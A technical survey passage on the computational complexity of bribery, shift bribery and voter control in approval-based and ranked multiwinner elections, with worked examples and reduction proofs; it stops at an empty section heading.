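GreedyCC and sequential PAV fill a committee one seat at a time. In each round, they permanently add the candidate who raises the CCAV or PAV score the most. GreedyCC elects the candidate with the most approvals, removes that candidate's supporters, and counts again among the remaining voters. Sequential PAV keeps those supporters but gives them less weight. A voter who already approves t elected members adds 1/(t + 1) to the score of any other candidate they approve. A fixed order of the candidates breaks ties, so there is always exactly one winning committee.

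Both rules reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. Suppose the best committee satisfies 100 voters and GreedyCC has so far satisfied 40. The k members of the best committee would together satisfy at least 60 more, so one of them would satisfy at least 60/k more, and GreedyCC picks a candidate who does at least as well. Each round therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k rounds, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e. The argument also works for PAV, because each additional approved member adds less to a voter's score.

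The loss is often small. An example from Lackner and Skowron has two seats and 23 voters, of whom three approve a and b, six approve a and d, four approve b, five approve c, and five approve c and d. PAV elects a and c with a score of 19. Sequential PAV starts with d, who has the most approvals, then adds c, for a score of 18.5.

Thiele proposed these procedures in the 1890s, and there are reasons to adopt them as rules. They run in polynomial time, and adding a seat never removes anyone already elected. Under CCAV and PAV, it can. For example, if two voters approve only a, three approve a and c, three approve b and c, and two approve only b, both rules elect c to a single seat but a and b to two seats. An employer who does not yet know how many people to hire may prefer the greedy versions, which rank the candidates.

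The drawback is that an early choice affects every later round. *On the Parallelizability of Approval-Based Committee Rules* (2025) proves that computing the winners is P-hard for both rules, so even a very large number of parallel processors probably cannot speed up the count dramatically. A briber can exploit the same dependence between rounds.

### Eight voters and two seats

In an election with two seats and alphabetical tie-breaking, eight voters cast the ballots ab, ab, ad, ad, bc, bc, cd and an empty one. Candidates a and b have four approvals each, and c and d have three. GreedyCC elects a and sets aside the four ballots that include a. Candidate c is on all three remaining nonempty ballots, so c takes the second seat.

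Now suppose the last voter approves b. Candidate b then has five approvals and wins the first seat. The remaining ballots are ad, ad and cd, so d, which is on all three, wins the second. The committee changes from {a, c} to {b, d}, although no voter has changed their mind about a, c or d.

A briber who wants d elected can therefore succeed by adding one approval for b. Adding one for d is not enough, because d then has four approvals but still loses the first seat to a, and c has more support than d in the second round. A briber who can add approvals only for d needs two. Deleting a from one of the ab ballots also works, because b then leads and d again wins the second seat.

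Voters can use the same trick. The last voter can get d elected by approving b, but not by approving d alone. *Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* shows that a voter who cares about only one candidate may also gain by approving others under sequential PAV, and that finding such a manipulation is NP-hard.

### Adding approvals only for p

If the briber can add approvals only for p, the rounds before p's election stay the same, because the rivals' scores do not depend on p's approvals. Faliszewski and colleagues use this in their 2017 paper to solve the problem in polynomial time. For each round, the algorithm runs the rule up to that round and works out how many more approvals p needs to win the seat. It then picks the round where those approvals cost the least.

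In the nine-voter election from the earlier sections, suppose ties go to p. Under GreedyCC, p needs six additions to tie with a in the first round. Once a is elected, only ballots 2 and 7 remain, which approve bc and bcp. Candidates b and c then have two approvals each and p has one, so p wins the second round if it is added to ballot 2. If ties go against p, it cannot win the second round, because it can only tie with b at two approvals. It must then win the first round, which takes seven additions.

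Individual prices make little difference under GreedyCC. An approval from any voter still in the count adds the same amount, so the briber buys the cheapest ones. Under sequential PAV, approvals differ in value as well as in price. In the second round of the nine-voter election, p has one point and b has 3.5, so p needs 2.5 more to draw level. As under PAV, an added approval is worth a full point on ballot 2 and half a point on the others. Suppose ballot 2 costs 5 and the others cost 2 each. Buying ballot 2 and three others costs 11, while buying five of the others costs 10. If ballot 2 costs 3 instead, buying it and three others costs only 9.

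This is a knapsack problem, and Faliszewski and colleagues use a standard approximation scheme that gets as close to the lowest cost as the briber likes. One version of such a scheme guesses the price P of the most expensive approval in the cheapest bribery and ignores approvals that cost more. It then rounds the remaining prices up to multiples of εP/n. The briber buys at most n approvals, so rounding adds at most εP to the total, which is at most ε times the lowest cost. Rounding also leaves few enough different prices that the voter-by-voter method used for SAV runs in polynomial time.

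In 2017, Faliszewski and colleagues suspected that the priced problem under sequential PAV is NP-hard, but left the question open. It still seems to be open. The 2026 robustness paper by Faliszewski and colleagues discusses the 2017 results but reports no answer. Any hard cases must involve many seats. In round t, each approval is worth 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., or 1/t. With ten seats, all of these are multiples of 1/2,520, so a table listing the lowest cost of each possible total has at most 2,520 entries per voter. The common denominator depends only on the number of seats, so the problem is FPT in the committee size.

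These algorithms rely on the fixed tie-breaking order. If p only has to win under some way of breaking ties, *Multiwinner Temporal Voting with Aversion to Change* (2024) proves that deciding whether p can win is NP-hard under both rules, even though finding one winning committee is easy. Bribery is therefore hard even with a budget of zero, as it is under CCAV and PAV.

### Pairs of candidates that carry a choice forward

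Faliszewski and colleagues show that every other variant is NP-hard for both rules, whether the briber adds approvals for any candidate, deletes approvals or moves them, and whether prices are unit or individual. Moving approvals remains NP-hard even if they can only be moved to p. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the lowest cost within any constant factor. Their proof adapts one that Bredereck and colleagues gave for shift bribery, in which the briber pays voters to move p up their rankings.

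In that version, each voter ranks the candidates and approves the top few, at least three. GreedyCC then counts the approvals. The proof starts from Set Cover, where h is the number of sets to pick. Each set S has two candidates, S⁺ and S⁻, and each element u has two, u⁺ and u⁻. The last pair is p and a rival p′. The committee has one seat per pair.

A large block of voters approves both members of each pair. Once one member wins a seat, the block drops out of the count and the other member has almost no supporters left, so each pair gets exactly one seat. The blocks differ in size, so the set pairs come first, then the element pairs, and p and p′ compete for the last seat. Within each set pair and element pair, the two candidates start level and the tie-breaking order favours S⁻ and u⁻. A few further voters link the pairs:

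- For each set S, one voter approves S⁻ and ranks p just below the approved places. A single shift replaces S⁻ with p on this ballot, so S⁺ wins the pair's seat.
- For each set S and each element u in it, one voter approves S⁺ and u⁻. If S⁺ wins a seat, this voter drops out, u⁻ falls behind and u⁺ wins.
- For each element u, one voter approves u⁺ and p′. If u⁺ wins a seat, p′ loses this supporter.

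All other voters rank p so low that changing their approvals would exceed the briber's budget. The rival p′ starts ahead of p by the number of elements plus h − 1, and wins ties. The h shifts give p h more supporters, so p can overtake p′ only if p′ also loses one supporter for every element. That happens only if the h chosen sets cover all the elements.

Suppose the sets are {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}, and h = 2. There are eight seats, and p′ leads p by five. Two shifts cut the lead to three. If the briber picks {1,2} and {3,4}, all four element seats go to different candidates, p′ loses four supporters and p wins by one. If the briber picks {1,2} and {2,3}, the seat for element 4 stays with 4⁻, so p′ loses only three supporters, ties with p and keeps the seat.

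The number of shifts equals h, so the problem is W[2]-hard when parameterized by that number. The winners can be computed quickly, but it is hard to decide which early seats to change so that the effects reach the last one.

Bredereck and colleagues prove the same result for the greedy rule with Borda scores, where a voter gives each candidate one point for every candidate ranked lower. A committee's score is the sum of the points each voter gives to their favourite member. The proof adds a candidate whom most voters rank first and who therefore always wins the first seat. After that, a voter adds to a candidate's score only if they rank that candidate above everyone already elected. Each ballot therefore matters only down to the first winner, so the chain of pairs works as before.

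### When support costs a candidate the seat

The construction so far does not rule out a good approximation, because a briber with more money could pay for more than h shifts and cover the elements with more sets. Bredereck and colleagues prevent this with another pair of candidates, q and q′, who compete for a seat just before p and p′ do. A large group of voters approves both q and p′. If q wins, these voters no longer count and the last round goes as before. If q′ wins, they still count and p cannot beat p′.

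The ballots have to make q win if the briber pays for at most h shifts, and q′ win otherwise. To do this, we can have each voter who approves some S⁻ also approve q′, and have h other voters approve only q. A voter drops out of the count when their S⁻ wins a seat, but a bribed voter no longer approves S⁻ and so still counts toward q′. Because ties go to q, q′ wins only if more than h voters are bribed.

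In the example with three sets, a third shift gives p another supporter but makes p lose the seat. Even with a hundred times the budget, a briber must still find exactly h sets that cover everything. Therefore, unless FPT = W[2], the problem has no constant-factor approximation for either rule, even in FPT time parameterized by the number of shifts.

An approximation algorithm that overspends can be useful only if extra support does no harm. A rule is candidate-monotone if a winning candidate who gains support always stays a winner. With ranked ballots, the greedy rules are not. *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2015) gives a small example for Borda scores, with two seats and these six rankings:

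- three voters with a, b, c, d
- one voter with b, c, d, a
- one voter with c, b, d, a
- one voter with d, a, c, b

Candidates a and b tie for the first seat with 11 points each. If a gets it, b and c tie for the second, so c can win. If the last voter moves c above a, then a falls to 10 points and b wins the first seat. The second seat then goes to a, so c cannot win.

Under GreedyCC or sequential PAV, adding an approval for a winner cannot delay that candidate's election. Peters makes the general point in *Candidate Monotonicity and Proportionality for Lotteries and Non-Resolute Rules* (2024) that monotonicity is much easier to achieve with approvals than with rankings. This is because moving a candidate past a rival in a ranking also weakens the rival. Moving an approval from a rival to the candidate does too. In the eight-voter election, GreedyCC elects a and c. If one of the ab voters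 moves an approval from a to c, c rises from three approvals to four but loses its seat. It ties with b for the lead, and b wins the tie. The only ballots without b are then ad, ad and cd, so d wins the second seat.

Additions can have this effect too if they help several candidates at once. The literature on approval rules, including *Monotonicity axioms in approval-based multi-winner voting rules* (2017), therefore treats support for one candidate and support for a group as separate properties. Lackner and Skowron give an example with three seats and 13 voters. One voter each approves {e}, {a}, {a, d} and {b, c, d}; three approve {b}, two approve {a, c}, two approve {c} and two approve {d}. GreedyCC elects c, then b, then d. If the voter who approves e also approves b and d, then b wins the first seat and most of c's supporters stay in the count. Two of them also approve a, who wins the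 second seat on a tie-break. The third seat goes to c, so d loses its seat despite gaining an approval.

### Few candidates or few voters

If there are few candidates, integer programs over ballot types also work for the greedy rules. For shift bribery, Bredereck and colleagues guess both the committee and the order in which its members win their seats. For each round, the program requires the guessed winner to raise the score at least as much as any other remaining candidate would, and more than any candidate who would win a tie against it.

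It is enough to guess the order in which candidates are elected, up to p. With ten candidates and five seats, there are 3,610 such sequences. The program for each of the longest sequences needs 35 comparisons, whereas under CCAV or PAV a program needs 251, one for each committee other than the guessed one.

The 2017 results for GreedyCC match those for CCAV, and the results for sequential PAV match those for PAV, whether the parameter is the number of candidates or the number of voters. With few voters, the proof for deletions and priced additions under GreedyCC uses the same flow method as the proof for CCAV.

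That method assumes that only the types present in the election matter, which is not quite true with a fixed tie-breaking order. For example, when there is one seat and every voter approves both x and p, the two candidates have the same type, but x wins if it comes first in the order.

The theorem still holds, because a different algorithm avoids the problem. It goes through the candidates in tie-breaking order and chooses new supporters for each. As it goes, it records the order in which the types first appear, along with p's type and place in that order. Under GreedyCC, only the first candidate of each type can win a seat by satisfying new voters, and any remaining seats go to candidates in tie-breaking order. The record therefore determines whether p wins, so the algorithm keeps only the cheapest way of producing each record. The number of possible records depends only on the number of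 voters.

The complexity of shift bribery with few voters depends on the scores the rule uses. If the rule counts the top few places as approvals, the only shift worth considering for each voter is the one that moves p into the last approved place. An algorithm can then try every group of voters, so the problem is FPT in the number of voters even though the rule is non-monotonic. With Borda scores, the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of voters, even with one seat.

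For monotone rules whose winners are easy to compute when there are few voters, the briber can still get close to the lowest cost by rounding each shift up, since moving p too far does no harm. Under the greedy Borda rule, moving p too far can do harm, and Bredereck and colleagues prove that if voters have weights, no algorithm that is FPT in the number of voters approximates the lowest cost within any constant factor unless FPT = W[1].

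The proof is a reduction from the problem of finding a clique with one vertex of each colour. The rule elects a vertex for each colour, then an edge for each pair of colours, and the briber's shifts determine which vertices and edges are elected. The last seat goes to p only if every elected edge joins two elected vertices. Bredereck and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds without weights.

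## Shift bribery under Chamberlin–Courant rules with ranked ballots

When voters rank the candidates, a campaigner helps p by persuading them to rank p higher, not by adding approvals, and moving p up further usually costs more. This is shift bribery, which the last section discussed for the greedy rules. Under other committee rules, its difficulty depends largely on how the rule converts positions into points.

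### Prices and scores

Every voter has a price function, which gives the cost of moving p up by one place, two places and so on. Leaving p in place costs nothing, and moving p farther never costs less. The 2016 paper by Bredereck and colleagues focuses on two kinds of price function. Under unit prices, each place costs one unit, while under all-or-nothing prices, there is a fixed cost for each voter, however far p moves. General price functions only have to meet the two conditions above.

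The 2019 paper by Faliszewski and colleagues illustrates general prices with Formula 1 racing. Each race is a voter who ranks the drivers, and the price of moving a driver up is how many seconds earlier that driver would have had to finish. The cheapest successful bribery is the smallest total speed-up that would have made the driver world champion.

Chamberlin–Courant rules for ranked ballots score a committee by each voter's highest-ranked committee member. Under t-approval-CC, the committee gets one point from every voter who ranks that member among the top t. Under Borda-CC, it gets the member's Borda score, which is the number of candidates the voter ranks lower. A committee with the most points wins, and finding one is NP-hard under both rules. The briber wants the preferred candidate p to belong to at least one winning committee, though Bredereck and colleagues note that their results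 also hold if p must be in all of them.

Suppose that five voters fill two seats from four candidates. From best to worst, their ballots are abpc, acbp, bapc, cbap and cpba.

| Committee | 2-approval-CC | Borda-CC |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 4 | 12 |
| a, c | 5 | 14 |
| a, p | 4 | 11 |
| b, c | 5 | 13 |
| b, p | 4 | 10 |
| c, p | 3 | 10 |

Under 2-approval-CC, {a, c} and {b, c} tie, and p must move up two places in total. The briber can move p from fourth place to second on ballot 4. All five voters then have a or p among their top two, so {a, p} joins the tie. Alternatively, the briber can move p up one place on ballots 1 and 3. The two former winners then drop to four points each, and {c, p} wins alone with five. Both plans cost two units at unit prices. If every voter instead charges one unit for a shift of any length, the first plan costs one unit and the second still costs two.

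Under Borda-CC, {a, c} leads {a, p} by three points, and a single shift can narrow such a gap by at most two. Moving p up one place on ballots 3 and 5 is enough, because it raises {a, p} and lowers {a, c} to 12 points each, and no other committee has more. On ballot 5, p moves from second place to first, which would change nothing under 2-approval-CC.

### Approval scores leave one useful shift per voter

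As noted in the last section, when a rule counts the top t places as approvals, the only useful shift moves p to place t. The candidate who was there drops out of the top t, so in effect the voter's approval moves from that candidate to p.

Shift bribery is then a special case of moving approvals to p at individual prices. The voter's ranking determines which rival loses the approval, whereas on an approval ballot the briber can choose.

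This helps a great deal under rules that elect the k candidates with the most points. Bribery with priced moves is NP-hard under AV, but Bredereck and colleagues show that shift bribery can be solved in polynomial time for any prices under Bloc voting, which is AV where each voter approves their top k candidates. The same holds when each voter approves only their first choice.

Their algorithm tries every final score T for p. For each T, it leaves alone the k − 1 rivals who would cost the most to lower to T and lowers the rest to at most T. If p is still short of T, it buys the cheapest remaining shifts. The result can cost more than necessary. Suppose there are two seats, p has no approvals, a has three, b has four and nobody else has more than one. Every voter who approves a or b ranks that candidate in the last approved place, and shifting p into that place costs 5 if it displaces a and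 3 if it displaces b. Displacing b twice costs 6 and leaves p and b tied for the second seat. But for T = 2, the algorithm leaves b alone, because lowering b to two approvals costs 6 and lowering a costs only 5. It displaces a once, then has to displace b once for p to reach two approvals, for a total of 8. No other T gives a lower total.

Dynamic programming solves this problem. The algorithm considers the rivals one by one and records in a table the lowest cost for each number of shifts bought and each number of rivals left ahead of p. The table has polynomially many entries, so the theorem still holds.

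Computing the winners under t-approval-CC is hard, but it is FPT in the number of voters. For each voter, the briber should either leave the vote alone or shift the preferred candidate just into the top t positions. An algorithm can therefore try every group of voters to bribe, as for the greedy rules, and with ten voters there are 1,024 groups regardless of the number of candidates. Shift bribery is thus also FPT in the number of voters, for any prices.

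### Few candidates

If there are few candidates, the integer programs from the earlier sections also work for rankings. Bredereck and colleagues use them to show that shift bribery at unit prices is FPT in the number of candidates under both Chamberlin–Courant rules and under k-Borda, which elects the k candidates with the highest Borda scores. The programs are much larger than for approval ballots. With ten candidates, there are 3,628,800 possible rankings but only 1,024 possible approval ballots.

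With individual prices, voters who have the same ranking are no longer interchangeable. This adds little difficulty under t-approval-CC, because each voter has only one useful shift and the briber can buy the cheapest shifts first. All-or-nothing prices also add little difficulty under Borda-CC and k-Borda, because the briber can move p to the top of every bought ballot at no extra cost. For general prices under these two rules, Bredereck and colleagues conjecture that newer integer programming methods would give an FPT algorithm.

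### Why Borda scores are hard with few voters

Borda-CC gives every position a different score, so a voter offers as many shifts as there are candidates above p. With m candidates and n voters, trying all the combinations takes roughly m^n steps, which gives only an XP algorithm for the number of voters. Bredereck and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of voters, even with unit prices and one seat. With one seat, Borda-CC and k-Borda are both the ordinary Borda rule.

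The proof starts from a version of Independent Set in which every vertex has one of h colours and the independent set must contain one vertex of each colour. Each vertex and each edge becomes a candidate. For each colour, one ballot lists the vertices of that colour, each followed by its edges, and then p. A second ballot lists the same candidates in reverse order, and then p. The remaining ballots have no useful shifts within the budget. They set the scores so that, even if the briber spends the whole budget, p ends one point behind every vertex and edge candidate who has not lost a point. So p must pass every vertex and edge candidate at least once.

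Suppose that a colour has three vertices, u, v and w, with two edges each. Its ballots begin as follows:

- u, u₁, u₂, v, v₁, v₂, w, w₁, w₂, p
- w₂, w₁, w, v₂, v₁, v, u₂, u₁, u, p

p needs at least seven shifts to pass all three vertices, and the budget allows exactly seven per colour. For example, p can pass w₂, w₁ and w on the first ballot and u, u₁, u₂ and v on the second, which misses v₁ and v₂, the two edges of v. Every other way of passing the three vertices with seven shifts also misses both edges of one vertex, and the briber can choose which vertex.

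An edge joins vertices of two colours, so it appears on the ballots of both. Candidate p passes the edge on at least one pair of ballots unless the briber chose both of its endpoints. So p can win exactly when the graph has an independent set with one vertex of each colour. The election has 4h + 2 voters.

### Getting close to the lowest cost

With few voters, an algorithm can still find a bribery whose cost is as close to the minimum as the briber likes. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015) developed the method for single-winner rules in *Prices Matter for the Parameterized Complexity of Shift Bribery*. Like the scheme for priced approvals under sequential PAV, the algorithm guesses the largest payment to any voter and rounds the prices, so that each voter has at most about n/ε + 1 different prices. For every combination of one price per voter, it moves p up each ballot as far as the price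 allows and checks whether p wins. The cheapest successful bribery it finds costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum.

The number of combinations does not depend on the number of candidates. For each guess of the largest payment, five voters give 11^5 = 161,051 combinations for an excess of 50%, and about 345 million for an excess of 10%.

On some ballots, p may move farther than in the cheapest bribery, which is harmless if the rule is candidate-monotone. The 2015 theorem omits this condition, although its proof relies on it. The 2016 paper adds it and extends the result to committees. Borda-CC is candidate-monotone because moving p up never lowers the score of a committee that contains p and never raises the score of one that does not.

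With all-or-nothing prices, monotonicity makes it possible to solve the problem exactly. For each voter, the briber again has only two sensible choices, to move p to the top or to leave p alone, so trying every group of voters to bribe is enough.

### Few shifts: one winner is easier than a committee

Under the exact Chamberlin–Courant rules, shift bribery is hard even when the campaigner needs only a few shifts. Deciding whether p already wins is NP-hard, so the problem is para-NP-hard when parameterized by the number of shifts.

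Under k-Borda the winners are easy to compute, so any difficulty comes from the bribery. With one seat, the problem is FPT in the number of shifts s. Each shift gives p one point and takes one point from the rival whom p passes. After s shifts, p has caught every rival who started at most s points ahead. Each stronger rival must lose at least one point, so p can win only if there are at most s of them. Ballots on which the same number of shifts takes p past the same stronger rivals are interchangeable apart from price, so the algorithm keeps only the s cheapest of each type and tries all the remaining possibilities.

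With several seats, up to k − 1 rivals may stay ahead of p, and there may be many ways to choose them. Bredereck and colleagues prove, by a reduction from Clique, that the problem is then W[1]-hard when parameterized by the number of shifts, even with unit prices.

Let N be the number of vertices and h the size of the clique. Each vertex is a candidate, and there are N − h + 1 seats. The vertex candidates all have the same score, and every other candidate has a lower score. For each edge, one ballot ranks its two endpoints first, then h³ dummies, then p. The budget is just enough to shift p to the top of h(h − 1)/2 of these ballots.

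If the briber spends the whole budget, p is still h − 1 points below the vertex candidates' original score, so at least h vertex candidates must lose h − 1 points each. The dummies limit the briber to moving p past vertices on at most h(h − 1)/2 ballots, and each of these ballots takes one point from each of two vertices. The total loss is then at most h(h − 1) points, exactly the number required, so the edges on those ballots must all join pairs of the same h vertices, which form a clique. For h = 3, the budget is 87 shifts. Three vertices must lose two points each, and p can pass vertices on only three ballots, so the three edges must form a triangle.

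With one seat, p would have to catch every vertex candidate, so the briber would have no choice of rivals to make. The table shows how the 2016 results compare with those for a single winner, at unit prices:

| Rule | Few candidates | Few voters | Few shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, one seat | FPT | W[1]-hard | FPT |
| k-Borda | FPT | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |
| t-approval-CC | FPT | FPT | Para-NP-hard |
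| Borda-CC | FPT | W[1]-hard | Para-NP-hard |

Bredereck and colleagues leave open what happens when a campaigner wants several candidates elected. *Coalition Tactics* (2026) studies a similar question for parliamentary elections, where the briber may move all the parties of a coalition up the rankings. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if there is no electoral threshold, but is NP-hard if there is one.

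### Polynomial-time approximation for Borda scores

Elkind and Faliszewski designed their two-approximation, described earlier for SAV, for shift bribery with one winner, but it also works for k-Borda because the argument does not depend on the number of seats. The 2019 paper by Faliszewski and colleagues gives an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the lowest cost for single-winner elections under Borda and every other rule that gives fixed points for each place.

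At unit prices, the algorithm first guesses the smallest sufficient number of shifts, s. It handles a rival exactly only if that rival starts more than (1 + ε)s points ahead of p. There are fewer than 1/ε such rivals, because each has to lose more than εs of the s points that all rivals lose together. Another εs shifts on any ballots are enough for p to catch everyone else. If s is large, the algorithm instead solves a linear program and rounds the result, which adds at most √s shifts. Combining the two methods gives a running time in which the exponent of the input size does not depend on ε.

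With other prices, the next point for p may cost far more than the previous one, so the briber can't rely on buying a few extra shifts at the end. The algorithm therefore tries every possibility for the 8/ε² voters who receive the largest payments and uses linear programs for the rest. For an excess of 10% (ε = 0.1), it must try every group of 800 voters, so the result matters mainly in theory.

These theorems concern a single winner, but a small change makes the first method work for k-Borda at unit prices. Up to k − 1 of the rivals who start far ahead may now stay ahead, so there can be nearly k − 1 + 1/ε such rivals. The algorithm tries every possible set of fewer than 1/ε rivals for p to catch, which takes polynomial time for any fixed ε. The exponent now grows as ε shrinks, and this is unavoidable unless FPT = W[1]. If the exponent did not depend on ε, one could set ε to 1/(2s), which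 leaves no room for even one extra shift, and solve the problem exactly in FPT time for the parameter s, which the Clique proof rules out.

### Pushing a candidate down

Destructive versions of election problems usually keep the attacker's actions and reverse the goal. For shift bribery, that would mean trying to keep a candidate d from winning by moving d up the rankings, which can never unseat a winner under a monotone rule and does not resemble negative campaigning. Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski (2018), in *Algorithms for Destructive Shift Bribery*, therefore let the attacker move d down. They consider single-winner rules and count the attack as a success if d is no longer the only winner.

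One example uses the Borda rule with the ballots bacd, dbac, dcab and dabc. Candidate d has nine points, and a and b have six each. Moving d down two places on the last ballot gives abdc, after which d and a have seven points each. One shift is not enough, because it leaves d with at least eight points and everyone else with at most seven.

Constructive shift bribery under Borda is NP-hard, but the destructive version can be solved in polynomial time for any prices. A constructive briber must make the preferred candidate p at least match every rival's score, and a shift that helps against one rival may help less against another. A destructive briber needs only one rival r to match the score of the targeted candidate d, so the algorithm can try each candidate as r. Moving d down j places on a ballot narrows the gap between d and r by j points, or by j + 1 if d passes r. For each r, the algorithm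 goes through the voters one by one and records the lowest cost of narrowing the gap by each possible amount. With n voters and m candidates, the gap is at most n(m − 1) points, so the table of costs has polynomial size.

The same method works for other rules that give fixed points for each place, unless both the points and the prices are extremely large. The problem is then NP-complete, by a reduction from Partition. But Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski show that the destructive problem is also NP-complete under the Copeland rule, which counts the head-to-head contests each candidate wins.

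No paper seems to have studied destructive shift bribery for rules that elect committees. Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski mention only that moving a candidate up in order to unseat them might be worth studying for committee rules that are not monotone. In their review of earlier work, Hota, Bandopadhyay and Dey (2025, *Shift Bribery over Social Networks*) list only the 2016 paper for committees, which is constructive, and the destructive results they list are for single-winner rules that eliminate candidates in rounds. Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017, *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules*) study a closer problem, which is how few swaps of neighbouring candidates change the result of a committee election in any way, but such a change need not remove a particular candidate. Yang, and Kusek and colleagues, study destructive bribery with approval ballots rather than ranked ones.

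The methods in this section settle several cases of the committee problem, where the briber must keep d out of every winning committee. This problem is hard under the exact Chamberlin–Courant rules, even with a budget of zero. Under t-approval-CC it is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the number of voters, because the only useful shift on a ballot moves d from the top t places to place t + 1.

Under k-Borda, the attacker needs k rivals to finish ahead of d. If k is small, an algorithm can try every group of k rivals and keep a table of the gaps between their scores and d's, so the problem is in XP for k. But a mirror image of the Clique proof, now with h seats, shows that it is W[1]-hard for k and for the number of shifts. The ballot for each edge ranks d first, then h³ dummies, then the edge's two endpoints. The other ballots give d a large enough lead that h vertex candidates must still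 gain h − 1 points each to overtake d after the attacker has spent the whole budget. The attacker can move d past vertices on at most h(h − 1)/2 ballots, so the edges on those ballots must form a clique. With one seat, keeping a candidate out under Borda scores is easier than getting one elected, but with many seats both problems are hard.

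## Adding or deleting voters

Even without changing any ballots, a chair may be able to decide which ones count. In control by adding voters, the chair may add up to ℓ voters from an unregistered pool whose votes the chair knows in advance. In control by deleting voters, the chair may remove up to ℓ registered voters.

In the nine-voter election with two seats, AV elects a and b, with seven and five approvals, while c has four. Suppose the chair wants to guarantee c a seat, and the pool contains three voters with the ballots c, ac and bc. The voter who approves both b and c does not help c overtake b, so the chair adds the other two. Candidate a then has eight approvals, c has six and b has five. The chair could instead delete voters 4 and 5, who both approve a and b, which leaves a with five approvals, c with four and b with three.

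Either plan also works for a destructive chair who wants to keep b out. Keeping a out is harder because a leads c by three approvals and each deletion narrows that lead by at most one, so the chair must delete four voters to put a behind c. Deleting voters 3, 4, 8 and 9 leaves a with three approvals and b and c with four each.

### One seat

Hemaspaandra and colleagues found that single-winner approval voting is resistant to constructive control by adding or deleting voters but vulnerable to the destructive versions. In constructive control, the chair wants a given candidate p to be the only winner, and in destructive control, the chair wants to prevent this.

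Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, give a short reduction from Set Cover to constructive control by adding voters. The candidates are the elements and p, and there are no registered voters at the start. For each set, the chair can add one voter, who approves every candidate except the elements of that set. All these voters approve p, so p beats an element only if the chair adds a voter who does not approve that element. Candidate p is therefore the sole winner exactly when the sets of the added voters cover all the elements.

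For the elements 1 to 4 and the sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}, the pool contains the ballots 34p, 14p and 12p, each approving p and the elements outside one set. Adding the first and third ballots gives p two approvals and every other candidate one. Adding the first two leaves candidate 4 tied with p. The number of added voters equals the number of chosen sets, so the problem is W[2]-hard when parameterized by the budget ℓ. It stays hard if p only needs a tie, because the same argument works with one registered voter who approves every element but not p.

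For deletions, each set has a registered voter who approves its elements. The other voters all approve p, and they also approve some elements so that every candidate has the same total number of approvals. Then p wins alone exactly when the deleted voters' sets cover all the elements.

Like the destructive briber in the last section, a destructive chair needs only one rival r to catch p. Voters who approve both or neither don't change the gap between p and r. The chair therefore adds voters who approve r but not p, or deletes voters who approve p but not r, until the two are tied, and repeats the calculation for every r. Deletion always works, because if p leads r by g approvals, at least g voters approve p but not r. The number of deletions needed is p's lead over the runner-up. The method also works under SAV if the chair starts with the shortest ballots, since a ballot with t names changes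 the gap by 1/t.

The constructive chair has to overtake every rival with the same few voters, which is a covering problem.

### How close a fast algorithm can get

Bui and colleagues show that constructive voter control under approval voting has a logarithmic approximation, as Set Cover does. Suppose the chair adds only voters who approve p. If a rival c has Δ ≥ 0 more approvals than p, at least Δ + 1 of the added voters must not approve c. These constraints, one for each such rival, form a covering integer program, which a known algorithm can approximate to within a factor proportional to ln m, where m is the number of candidates. The reduction from Set Cover preserves the size of each solution, so no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor unless P = NP. The same bounds hold for deleting voters and for weighted voters.

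These theorems cover elections with one winner. For AV with any fixed number of seats k, the same method works if the algorithm tries every group of k − 1 rivals who may stay ahead of p and drops the inequalities for those rivals.

Approximation fails for another kind of voter control, in which the chair splits the voters into two groups. Each group holds a first round, and all the voters then choose among the winners. Under approval voting, deciding whether any split makes p the only winner is NP-hard, so finding even a poor solution whenever one exists is also NP-hard.

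### Getting candidates onto a committee

In Yang's paper on constructive control, the chair can have up to k favourites, who must all belong to every winning committee. With one seat, CCAV and PAV are the same rule as AV, so control is hard under them too. With more seats, control under these two rules is hard even if the chair may not add or delete anyone.

SAV differs from AV even with one seat, and Yang proves separately that adding and deleting voters are NP-hard for SAV in that case. The proof for deletions again uses exact cover by triples. In the three-by-three grid from the bribery proofs, every candidate has one point. Two more voters approve p, one along with one dummy candidate and the other along with two, so p has 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. If the chair deletes the three row voters, every candidate in the grid falls to 2/3 and p wins. If the chair deletes three voters and none of them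 approves some grid candidate, that candidate keeps its full point and beats p. With enough dummy candidates whom nobody approves, the proof also covers NSAV.

Yang (2023), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, extends the constructive results to GreedyCC and sequential PAV. Under both rules, adding voters is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the budget, for any fixed number of seats. Deleting voters is NP-hard even when nobody approves more than three candidates and no candidate has more than two supporters. For one seat, the proof reduces from Vertex Cover. Each vertex of a graph becomes a voter, and each edge becomes a candidate supported by its two endpoints. Two more voters approve only p, and ties go against p. Candidate p wins exactly when every edge candidate loses a supporter, which happens when the deleted voters form a vertex cover.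 For example, if the graph is a triangular prism, this takes four deletions, two from each triangle.

Yang finds only one polynomial case of constructive voter control, deleting voters under minimax approval voting. This rule measures the distance between a ballot and a committee as the number of candidates on which they differ, and it elects the committee whose largest distance to any voter is smallest. If the committee size k is fixed, an algorithm can try every committee W that contains all the favourites with every distance x. For each pair, it must delete exactly the voters whose distance from W is more than x. It then checks whether the number of deletions is within the budget and whether every committee that lacks a favourite is still more than x away from some remaining voter.

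Adding voters under the same rule is NP-hard even with one seat, because the chair must find new voters such that every unwanted committee is far from at least one of them. Yang thought this was the first natural rule for which adding and deleting voters differ in complexity, but Bui and colleagues cite a 2012 result that adding voters is easy and deleting them is NP-complete when each voter gives one point to each of their top three candidates.

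### Keeping one candidate off a committee

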